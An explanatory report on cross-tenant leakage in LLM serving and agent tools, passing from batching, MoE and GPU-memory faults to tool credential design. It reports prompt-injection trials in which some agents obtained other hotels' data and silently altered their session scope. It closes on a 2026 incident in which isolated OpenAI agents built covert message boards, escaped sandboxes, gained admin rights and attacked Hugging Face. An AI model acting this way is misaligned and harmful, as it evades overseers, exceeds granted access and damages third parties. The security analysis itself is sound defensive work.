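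One tenant's request can still slow down another's in the same batch. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, for a request with 10,000 tokens of context, each new token took about 8 milliseconds, but 11.08 when the batch also contained a request with 128,000 tokens, and 14.39 with two such requests. A tenant who saw a slowdown like this might guess that someone else was working on long documents, but not what the documents said.

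### Rounding that depends on the batch

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch. Each processor core can add up a whole row when there are many requests, but when there are few, several cores may split a row to avoid leaving any idle. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason why services answer the same prompt differently even when they always pick the most likely token. The company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All 1,000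 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

All 1,000 replies were identical when the routines added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of these routines was slower than ordinary vLLM, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies.

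The variation does not disclose anyone's text, because it comes from the size of the batch, not the contents of the other requests. The service still technically fails Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test, since deleting the accountant's requests can change the receptionist's reply. But the receptionist could learn at most something about how busy the server was.

Rounding matters most when two continuations are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, small early differences can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that batching can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, but rarely does. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested a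 change in 0.51 percent of safety tests. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected cases, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, including some ordinary capability questions, the result changed in 22 on standard vLLM and in none with batch-invariant routines.

Kadadekar also varied the kinds of requests that ran at the same time and found no overall effect. That test could have missed a difference of less than 4.7 percentage points, and it confirmed in only 22.1 percent of cases that requests had shared a batch.

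### Faults in the server's bookkeeping

Keeping rows separate also depends on the server's records of which row and cached blocks belong to each request. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends a model server overlapping requests and varies their timing to find failures that no single request would cause. The program found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and the developers had confirmed 10 of them when the paper appeared.

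In one confirmed fault, CVE-2026-7141, a request could pick up stale cached numbers left by another request. Researchers gave a server maths problems with known answers in three conditions: alone, beside an ordinary request, and beside a request that triggered the fault. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, some were wrong but still fluent, and the server reported no error.

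To distinguish such a fault from rounding, the program replays the request and finds the first token that differs. Let *L* be the logarithm of each token's probability at that point in the replay, *y* the original token and *y*′ the new one. The program calculates

Δ = *L*(*y*′) − *L*(*y*).

If Δ is 0.02, the new token was only about 2 percent more likely than the old one, and rounding could easily have changed which one was chosen. If Δ is 5, the new token was nearly 150 times as likely, which suggests that the server did something different the first time.

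Zhao and colleagues also changed the text of the triggering request, but the wrong answers stayed identical, so the fault did not behave like a direct leak of one user's words to another. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the fault allowed unauthorised modification.

A different fault caused denial of use, the third problem on their list. One client, which never had more than one request running, almost completely blocked service to eight others. Before the test, those eight typically waited 12 milliseconds for a first token. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Normal service returned when the client stopped.

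Someone could also build a leak into the model itself. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) shows that a person who can alter a model's architecture, the sequence of operations it performs, can add an operation that passes data between users in a batch. This is a risk for operators who run model files from untrusted sources. The paper proposes a check that traces data through all the operations and can prove that no user's input influences another's output. The proof covers the model's design, but not faults in the server's bookkeeping.

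### Capacity limits in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token.

If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, that expert holds up the others. Some designs therefore limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch:

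capacity = *k* × *C* × *T* / *n*,

where *k* is the number of experts per token, *C* a margin that the operator chooses, *T* the number of tokens in the batch and *n* the number of experts. Once an expert is full, the layer drops further tokens assigned to it or sends them to a different expert. One user's tokens can then take the places that another user's tokens needed.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated the effect in what they called a toy setting in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. They modified Mixtral, which normally sets no limit on how many tokens each expert can take, so that each expert could take 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch (*k* = 2, *C* = 1.6, *n* = 8). They placed a request for the sum of 1 and 1 last in a batch of eight requests and chose the other seven to fill an expert it needed. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The interference failed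 when each expert could take at least half the batch. They assumed that one party wrote all the other requests, controlled their order and could see the model's output scores.

Later that year, Yona and colleagues showed that expert-choice routing, a related design, could leak text. Each expert selects the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, so a change in one user's output can reveal which tokens another user sent. They recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words. Their test used only the first two layers of Mixtral, with a different router and some numbers rounded to create exact ties. The observer had a copy of the model, controlled the batch and could have the same secret word processed repeatedly, using up to 100 queries per letter on average. Yona and colleagues considered the method infeasible against real systems at the time.

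Leading open-weight models do not meet these assumptions in their standard form. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each token in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 can use its own highest-scoring experts. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that serving systems generally do not enforce balance between experts while a model is in use, so an overloaded expert causes delay instead of dropped tokens. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs, which must all wait for the busiest one. On eight GPUs, Huang and colleagues' unbalanced requests increased the wait for a first token by 20 to 148 percent. A closed model may use another routing rule, which customers can't check unless the provider publishes it.

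### Proposals that would make answers depend on the batch again

Operators have a reason to give up this independence. In a batch of 16 requests, where each token uses 8 of 128 experts, the expected number of experts that the chip must load is

128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)¹⁶) ≈ 82.

Oncescu and colleagues reduce this number by guaranteeing each token only its few highest-ranked experts and letting it also use any that the chip must load for someone else's tokens. The method cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39 percent for one Qwen3 model and 15 percent for a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *XShare* (2026) and *BASE* (2026) also choose experts for the batch as a whole. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes bringing back capacity limits, and reports that dropping 12 percent of the overloaded tokens made one version of Mixtral 85 percent faster.

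Unlike rounding, these methods make a reply depend on what the neighbours' requests contain. The receptionist's words might go to a particular expert only because it was loaded for the accountant's invoices. Oncescu and colleagues guarantee each token a minimum set of experts, which protects the quality of the answer but doesn't remove the dependence. The dependence matters even if nobody can read the invoices this way, since Yona and colleagues expected other routing rules that break independence to have similar weaknesses. A cautious provider could use these methods only in single-tenant batches, but smaller batches would lose some of the savings.

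### Memory left on the accelerator

Data can also leak between programs that run one after another on the same GPU. Each part of a GPU has a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space. In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so a program could read data left by the previous one, even if the previous program belonged to another user or ran in a different container.

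On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the reply with high precision. The researchers could turn the leaked numbers into words because the model's weights were public.

| Vendor | Status in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | A17 and M3 processors had fixes, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
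| AMD | Devices still affected while AMD looked into remedies |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update fixed some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices affected, with a fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Both companies said their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No leak in Trail of Bits' tests |

The remedy is for the GPU to clear local memory before any other program can run. Trail of Bits found that one set of AMD drivers cleared it in a separate job, so another user's program could run before that job.

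Trail of Bits thought many cloud services were probably safe, because they either give a customer the whole GPU or physically partition it, but it had too little information to be certain. Partitioning separates programs from one another, but not the firm from the clinic if one model server handles both, because their data are then in the same partition. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a program's memory from the rest of the machine, has the same limit, because tenants inside one protected server still depend on that server to keep their requests apart.

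### The same weights for everyone

The weights are normally read-only while a model is in service, so one session can't use them to leave a message for another. Some servers add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a particular customer or task, and have to track which ones each request needs. Zhao and colleagues found a mix of valid requests that made SGLang lose track of its loaded adapters and crash. The crash stopped the service for everyone but did not change the common weights.

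Identical weights give every copy the same weaknesses. Suppose a provider uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each copy misses 1 percent of malicious emails. Both would miss only 0.01 percent if their errors were independent, but if they missed the same emails, the rate would stay at 1 percent and the second copy would add no protection. The actual rate is probably in between, since the copies have different instructions and some randomness in their replies.

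Customising a model may not remove such a weakness. Huang and colleagues found that Mixtral and its fine-tuned variants (versions that developers had trained further) were prone to similar imbalances between experts, which suggests that the problem arose in the original training. An attacker who finds a text that misleads the clinic's agent can therefore try it on the firm's agent too, and both could fail without anything passing between their sessions.

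Information can still pass through the weights if the provider later trains on session records. A fact or habit from one customer's sessions could then reach everyone who uses the new version, even if those sessions were fully isolated while they ran. In the 2026 case of OpenAI's agents and the package repository, training carried over a habit of communicating. To prevent this, a provider has to control which session records it trains on, because separate sandboxes and caches don't affect what a later model learns.

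## Shared tools and credentials

An agent with its own virtual machine, memory store and cache can still receive another customer's records from a tool. Agents for many customers usually call the same tool server, which often reads from one database through one account. In that case, customers' data stays separate only if the server builds each query correctly and applies the right person's permissions.

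### From the model's arguments to the database

Suppose 300 hotels use one booking service, and each hotel is a tenant. A regional manager may see 40 of them. The manager opens a session about hotel 17 and asks its agent for tonight's arrivals. An MCP server has already given the agent a list of tools, with the name of each tool and the arguments it accepts. The call then goes through these steps:

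1. The model writes a call to a reservations tool, with the hotel number 17 and a limit of 50 rows as arguments.
2. The harness, or a proxy beside it, sends the call to the tool server with the manager's credential, for example a signed token that lists the 40 hotels.
3. The server checks the signature and confirms that hotel 17 is on the list.
4. The server puts the number into a database query and runs it under its own account, which may be able to read all 300 hotels.
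5. The rows go back to the harness, which adds them to the model's context.

The model, not the manager, chose the number 17 in the query after reading everything in its context, which may include emails and guests' notes. If the model writes 23 instead, every later step still works as designed, and the server returns hotel 23's guests because the manager is allowed to see that hotel too. The agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the request leaves through a tool the agent is supposed to use.

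### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older program that misused its authority in this way. In the 1970s, the company Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

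Tymshare's engineers could not fix this by having the compiler check file names, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have good reasons to write there. The engineers then added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using for each request, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and not all permissions concerned files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 logical operators.

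Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting with both its own authority and the user's, which it could not keep apart. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having access to that file.

The booking service's tool server would be a confused deputy if it used its own database account for anyone who supplied a hotel number. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists the confused deputy among the risks for MCP servers that act as proxies. Checking the manager's token prevents this version of the problem, but the agent is also a deputy, because it holds the manager's authority over 40 hotels and chooses which hotel each call is for.

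### The stochastic deputy

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, define this second problem. They call a deputy stochastic when all of the following hold:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects which part to use.
- Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input can lead to different choices.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can place text there can compete with the user's instructions.

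Earlier remedies for confused deputies assumed a program that could reliably tell instructions from data. A language model receives both as text in one context, and testing can't prove that it will always tell them apart, because a long run of correct choices only limits the likely error rate. If a service received 10,000 bad requests a day, a filter that missed 0.1 percent of them would still let through about 10 a day.

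Let *E*(*p*) be the set of tenants that the credential of user *p* covers, and Rows(*t*) the data of tenant *t*. Baig and colleagues express what a misled agent can reach as

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over every *t* in *E*(*p*).

An agent can reach the rows of every tenant that its credential covers, whichever tenant the user is working on. If a manager's credential covers 40 of 300 hotels and each hotel has 5,000 reservations, a session about hotel 17 needs at most 5,000 rows, but the agent can reach 200,000. The server's check blocks access to the 1.3 million rows of the other 260 hotels, but not to the rows of the 39 hotels that the manager may see and did not ask about.

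### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested how much of this exposure comes from the tool's list of arguments. They gave agents hotel tasks for a user who could see three hotels and was working on one. In the first version of the tool, the agent supplied a hotel number and the server checked it against the user's permissions. The second version had no hotel argument and took the hotel from the session. The third kept the first version's design and added a standing instruction to the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

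The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. Some agents reached the tools through MCP and others through a command line. Two small local models used a direct interface, which the paper groups with the command line as one transport. The researchers counted a leak whenever a tool result contained another hotel's data, using the server's log rather than the agent's own account.

In some trials, the user claimed to be preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for a second hotel. The table shows how often the agent obtained them.

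| Model | Hotel number checked by the server | Same, with an instruction not to look elsewhere | No hotel number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
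| All | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 12 of 56 |

With the checked hotel number, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials. The server supplied it all 26 times because the researchers had built it to accept any hotel that the user could see. The number of attempts is more informative, since it shows that an ordinary-sounding request was enough to make most of the models try.

Some hotel companies would not call this a leak, because the user had permission to see both hotels and asked for both. But the server would have treated the call the same way if the request had come from a stranger's email. Baig and colleagues argue that better detection cannot settle such cases, because they depend on who has the authority to widen the task, and one cannot determine that from the wording of the request.

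The researchers also made cruder attempts, adding either a fake system directive to the user's message or an instruction to a guest's note that the tool returned. Agents obtained another hotel's data in 46 of 132 such trials with the checked hotel number. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini both followed the fake directive in all 18 trials. Gemini also followed the guest's note in 9 of 18, while GPT-5.4 mini never did. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models followed neither. An operator who changes models could therefore get a very different failure rate without changing any of its own code.

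The standing instruction worked in all 33 trials, but only Claude's 18 trials are evidence that it had an effect, because the GPT-5.6 models had already refused without it. For all 33 trials together, the researchers calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate with an upper limit of 10 percent. They did not test the instruction on the models that had been easiest to mislead.

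### Removing the tenant parameter

Baig and colleagues propose that no tool should accept an argument that could select another tenant's data. Instead, the server reads the permitted tenants from a token signed by the identity provider, the service that handles logins. The agent cannot alter the token without invalidating the signature. Software below the tools then restricts every query to those tenants, so developers cannot forget the restriction when they write a new tool.

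The condition also has to cover every table in a query. In the booking system the researchers studied, hotels shared a guest registry, and a reservation at one hotel could point to a guest record that another had created. In the worst case they found, 15.72 percent of the rows did so, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. A query limited to one hotel's reservations could therefore still return another hotel's guest details.

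In the trials, the tool without a hotel number never accepted a request for another hotel. However, the agent obtained the other hotel's data in 12 of the 56 comparison trials because the test environment stored the session's scope (the hotel it was limited to) where agents could change it. Eleven of the 12 agents used Gemini and one used GPT-5.4 mini, and none told the user what it had done. The researchers' first monitor detected only 5 of the 12 cases, but they found all 12 using a record of the scope in force at each call.

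A signed token should prevent this. The researchers' production server rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials they sent, but they did not test whether it accepted a valid one. Removing an agent's command-line access also helps, but the results don't show that such access leads every model to change its scope. Claude did not change its scope in 15 trials with a command line or in 15 without one.

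The remedy is less complete for the manager with 40 hotels. The experiment limited the session to one hotel, but the production design takes its scope from the user's whole token. It formally guarantees that every returned row belongs to some tenant in *E*(*p*), and those tenants together hold the same 200,000 rows as before. The design also lets the agent choose among those tenants through a separate tool, so a misled agent could choose the wrong one. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the credential's permissions and not necessarily the one tenant the session concerns. To limit access to 5,000 rows, the service has to issue a credential for hotel 17 alone.

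### What the database has to do

The check can also be slow. A database normally uses an index to go straight to one hotel's rows. If the session holds a list of permitted hotels, the obvious way to apply it is to pass each row's hotel number through a function, but then the database has to scan the entire index instead of looking up the permitted hotels directly. With a list of three hotels, one such query took a median of 5.8 seconds.

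Baig and colleagues got the same result in 0.1 seconds, 57 times as fast, by turning the list into a small table and joining it to the data. This worked only for tables that had an index on the hotel number, and about a fifth of the tables they examined lacked one.

The production system could not use the faster method because that method required changes to the main database. Instead, a module in the application added the condition to each query. With the module, the median time was 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels and 10 seconds for one with 15, because the database switched to a slower search plan somewhere between the two. The faster method took 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. It was also safer, because a program that bypassed it would get an error, whereas a program that bypassed the module could read every hotel's data.

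Most of this delay comes from the database's design. For a user with three hotels, the module added 387 milliseconds to a plain query, and 346 of those came from a filter for deleted records that had no suitable index. The researchers expect a better index to remove most of the delay, but they could not test this on their read-only copy of the database.

Opening a new connection for every request added 638 milliseconds, while a typical query took 30. The measurement included a private network link, so the delay would probably be shorter for a server next to its database. The researchers avoided reusing connections because a reused one can keep the previous user's scope, and a correct query from the next user would return the wrong hotel's data. After measuring the delay, they suggested reusing connections and resetting the scope each time. They had not tried this because a faulty reset would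 cause the same silent leak.

### The Asana exposure of June 2025

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI assistants could read and change its customers' projects. On 4 June, Asana found a bug in the server that could have exposed one organisation's information to MCP users in another. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana ruled out a hack or malicious activity.

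All the organisations that used the feature shared one server. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard says there was no indication that other users had viewed any of it. The quoted notice does not explain the bug, so it is unclear whether the server failed to keep tenants separate in a query, a cache or a reply.

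Asana took the server offline on the day it found the bug and corrected the code. It notified customers on 16 June, told them to delete any data that wasn't theirs, and made them reconnect manually. On its status page, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), the company described the interruption as maintenance until 16 June, when it first mentioned a bug. The server was working again on 17 June.

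### Replies that went to the wrong client

A tool server can check the right credential and query the right rows but still send the results to the wrong customer. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7*, published on 4 February 2026, describes such a fault in the official TypeScript library for building MCP servers.

The shared object was the transport, the part of the program that records which connection is waiting for which reply. Client programs number their requests from 0, so two clients often use the same number. Suppose the accounting firm and the clinic use one tool server with one transport. The accountant's agent sends request 3 for unpaid invoices, then the receptionist's agent sends its own request 3 for the staff calendar. The transport's record of the second request replaces its record of the first. When the invoices are ready, the server looks up number 3 and sends them to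 the clinic.

A related fault arose when a server created a new transport for each client but connected every transport to one shared server object. Progress messages, questions to the user and some final replies could then go to the wrong client. Servers were not affected if they created both objects anew for each session or request, or if they had only one client.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the library as affected. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when a program tries to reuse these objects unsafely. Other software inherited the fault, including mcp-handler, a package for connecting MCP servers to web applications. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warned mcp-handler users in April that login details, as well as tool results, could leak between clients. The advisories describe possible leaks and do not report any actual victims.

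The official Python library had a simpler fault in an experimental feature for long-running tasks. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), the server did not check which session had created a task, so any client could read the task's results or cancel it. Version 1.27.2 fixed this in July.

### Handles after the end of MCP sessions

MCP stopped using sessions in its 28 July 2026 version. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, each request now carries all the details the protocol needs, and any copy of a server can answer it. If a server must keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking, it issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument.

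This removes one kind of shared state but puts another identifier under the model's control. As with message history identifiers, the server should check on every call that the handle belongs to the tenant in the verified credential, because even a handle too long and random to guess can be copied from a context or a log.

PPC Land reports that the protocol's designers also removed the command for listing tasks, for a similar reason. They concluded that there was no safe way to limit it to one client's tasks without sessions.

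### One service account or a credential for each session

Operators often give a tool server one service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. This is easy to set up and lets the server keep connections open for everyone, but every session depends on the server to limit each request correctly. The table compares the shared account with narrower credentials, using the same 300 hotels.

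| Credential behind the tool call | Rows within its authority | Whom the database's log can identify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account for all | 1,500,000 | Only the service, unless the server adds a name | One missing condition exposes every hotel |
| The manager's own credential | 200,000 | The manager | It covers 39 hotels that the task doesn't need |
| A short-lived credential for this session and hotel 17 | 5,000 | The manager and the session | The service must issue and check one for each session |

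The numbers for the narrower credentials apply only if the database or a layer below the tools enforces the credentials' limits. If the server checks the manager's token and then queries the database through an unrestricted account, a bug in the server can still expose data from all 300 hotels.

An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little to stop an agent from misusing its own credential during the session. An agent with a 10-minute token for 40 hotels can reach 200,000 rows, and it may need only a few calls to read the sensitive ones. Limiting the token to one hotel reduces the exposure from the first call onward. It might also save time in Baig and colleagues' production system, where queries took 1.4 seconds for a user with one hotel and 10.8 seconds for a user with 30.

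Separate credentials also make it easier to trace what happened, but only if each session uses its own. In the 373 trials, some agents made calls under another trial's session, and the log listed those calls under the wrong agent. Because of this, one Claude trial at first appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction. The researchers corrected the record by comparing the times of the calls.

A shared credential can also cause problems outside the database. It makes separate customers look like one to an outside provider, which is how relays merged their customers' prompt caches. Operators also have to choose between shared and separate credentials for other tools, including the package repository through which OpenAI's agents communicated in 2026.

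The main disadvantage of a narrow credential is that it blocks tasks that involve several tenants. If the manager wants to compare hotels 17 and 23, a token for hotel 17 will not work. The application could let the manager select both hotels on a screen that the agent cannot control, and then issue a new token for those two. The agent could then access 10,000 rows for that task, but none from the other 38 hotels. This adds a step for the manager, so it may be worth requiring only for tools that return personal data or change records.

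## Isolated agents that communicated through a shared package repository

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate containers began leaving each other notes in an internal package repository. They used a login that the company had given many of them for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository, and some of them later broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

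The agents were working on training exercises and tests in a research environment, not for customers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, so the case is not evidence that one ChatGPT user could reach another's session. But many commercial services also run each session in its own sandbox and let all the sandboxes call the same servers.

### The repository and the common login

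A package repository is a server that stores software for other programs to install. OpenAI hosted one, JFrog's Artifactory, inside its research environment. Each training or test run had its own container, and many runs had no direct internet access. When an agent needed a package, its container requested it from Artifactory, which could download the package from the internet and keep a copy. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce direct contact with outside sites and make installation more reliable. Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

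OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says most agents in training and tests were supposed to stay isolated from one another. In some exercises, agents had an official tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging messages with them. The agents that left notes in Artifactory communicated outside that tool, often while working on unrelated tasks.

### From a missing file to a message board

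On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file there. OpenAI later found that agents had written a file to Artifactory as early as 20 April.

The first message came on 12 May, when an agent in another run could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI says the agents did this with the login they already had, without exploiting a vulnerability.

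Agents then used the board to help them get past other restrictions. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On 26 June, they used another flaw to gain administrator rights from the common login.

OpenAI had two early warnings. An internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board in late May and also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

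### The outage, the rebuild and the new channel

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. The next day, staff found an unauthorised administrator-level user, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests agents could make. They also rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the erasure was a side effect, because the leaders of the response did not yet know how significant the board was.

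Tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first runs in their data had started, some agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again, by a different method.

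At about 23:00, an agent that was unaware of those messages started a second board elsewhere in Artifactory. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents were using the same repository, so it left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the second board, which became the main one.

### What the outside investigators counted

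About 1,200 agents took part in the main board up to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimate that a few thousand more items were too hard to classify. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, and asked questions or made requests in about 19,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Even if it had launched only 20,000, about 6 percent took part.

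The board also preserved information after a run ended. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent used them to continue the work and assigned jobs to other agents. The board therefore served as a long-term memory that OpenAI had not provided, shared by runs that were supposed to start separately.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and flaws in the company's software. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened controls on its server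 clusters and reported the incident to law enforcement. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

The investigators had unusual access, but within limits that affect what their report can support:

- OpenAI set the period in scope at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.
- They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for traces of the main board. Some activity was missing from the records, and they estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board.
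- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators state that, except where they note it, this removed nothing important to their conclusions.
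- The effects of training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's repairs were all out of scope.

The July counts therefore have independent support, although OpenAI supplied the underlying data. The account of May and most of June, and the findings about training and safeguards, depend on OpenAI alone.

### Why separate containers did not prevent this

The containers kept the agents' files and programs separate, but the agents needed access to Artifactory, which was outside the containers, to install anything. Any agent could write to Artifactory and read what other agents had written. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that a store that allows this is a message board, even if its owner doesn't want it to be.

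The shared login made the problem worse because Artifactory could not distinguish one run from another. A separate login for each run would have shown which run wrote each note and allowed Artifactory to limit what each run could read. But separate logins alone would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared login on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new channel by 8 July. Wijk and colleagues note that the main board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

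Artifactory kept a record of the packages that agents had fetched, and other agents could see it. Before any agent left a message, at least one had inferred from this record that others were running at the same time. The record was a side channel, because the agents that had fetched the packages were not trying to signal anything. The repository became a covert channel once agents began using it to communicate.

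The repository could also have let one run change the software that another received. On 9 July, an agent got Artifactory to store a software image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted one. A later run that requested the trusted image could have received and executed the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any run did.

The table compares the barriers that OpenAI had in place or added with what the agents could still share.

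| Barrier | What it separated or removed | What agents still had in common |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Files and running programs | Artifactory |
| No direct internet access | Direct connections to outside sites | Artifactory, which could reach the internet |
| Removal of the common login, 5 and 6 July | The credential that agents had used for the first board | Functions that worked without it |
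| Rebuild of Artifactory, 6 July | Stored messages | New places to write |
| Removal of Artifactory from the environment, after 20 July | The repository itself | Any other service that several runs could reach |

Agents also broke out of their sandboxes. On 9 July, two separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. Both new boards were already in use by then, so stronger containers would not have prevented the messages. Giving each run its own microVM would have left the same gap if all the runs could still write to one repository.

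Artifactory did not meet Lampson's condition for programs that a confined program may call, because it kept what one run left behind, made it available to the next run, and could connect to the internet. It was also the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise.

A few agents also passed material to each other outside Artifactory, for example through datasets on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think these routes carried a small minority of the communication. The routes required internet access, which many of the agents were not supposed to have.

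### Unsolved tasks and long runs

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

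Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. That is more than the share OpenAI found unsolved, so if both figures are right, models must have found some correct answers by other means. Either way, the test gave many agents a problem they could not solve and no good way to stop. The events of 8 and 12 May began similarly, with tasks that depended on files the agents could not get.

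Agents with higher limits on reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may generate while working on a problem, were also more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board. OpenAI set a range of limits, some far above those in its products, to measure the most the agents could do.

Longer running time could explain this result even if longer reasoning doesn't make a model more inclined to break rules. An agent that works for days has more chances to find the board than one that stops after an hour, and the board grew over those days. A fairer comparison would give agents the same number of hours with access to an active board and vary only how much they reasoned. The practical risk for an operator is similar under either explanation, because customers increasingly want agents for long runs on hard problems.

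### What carried over through training

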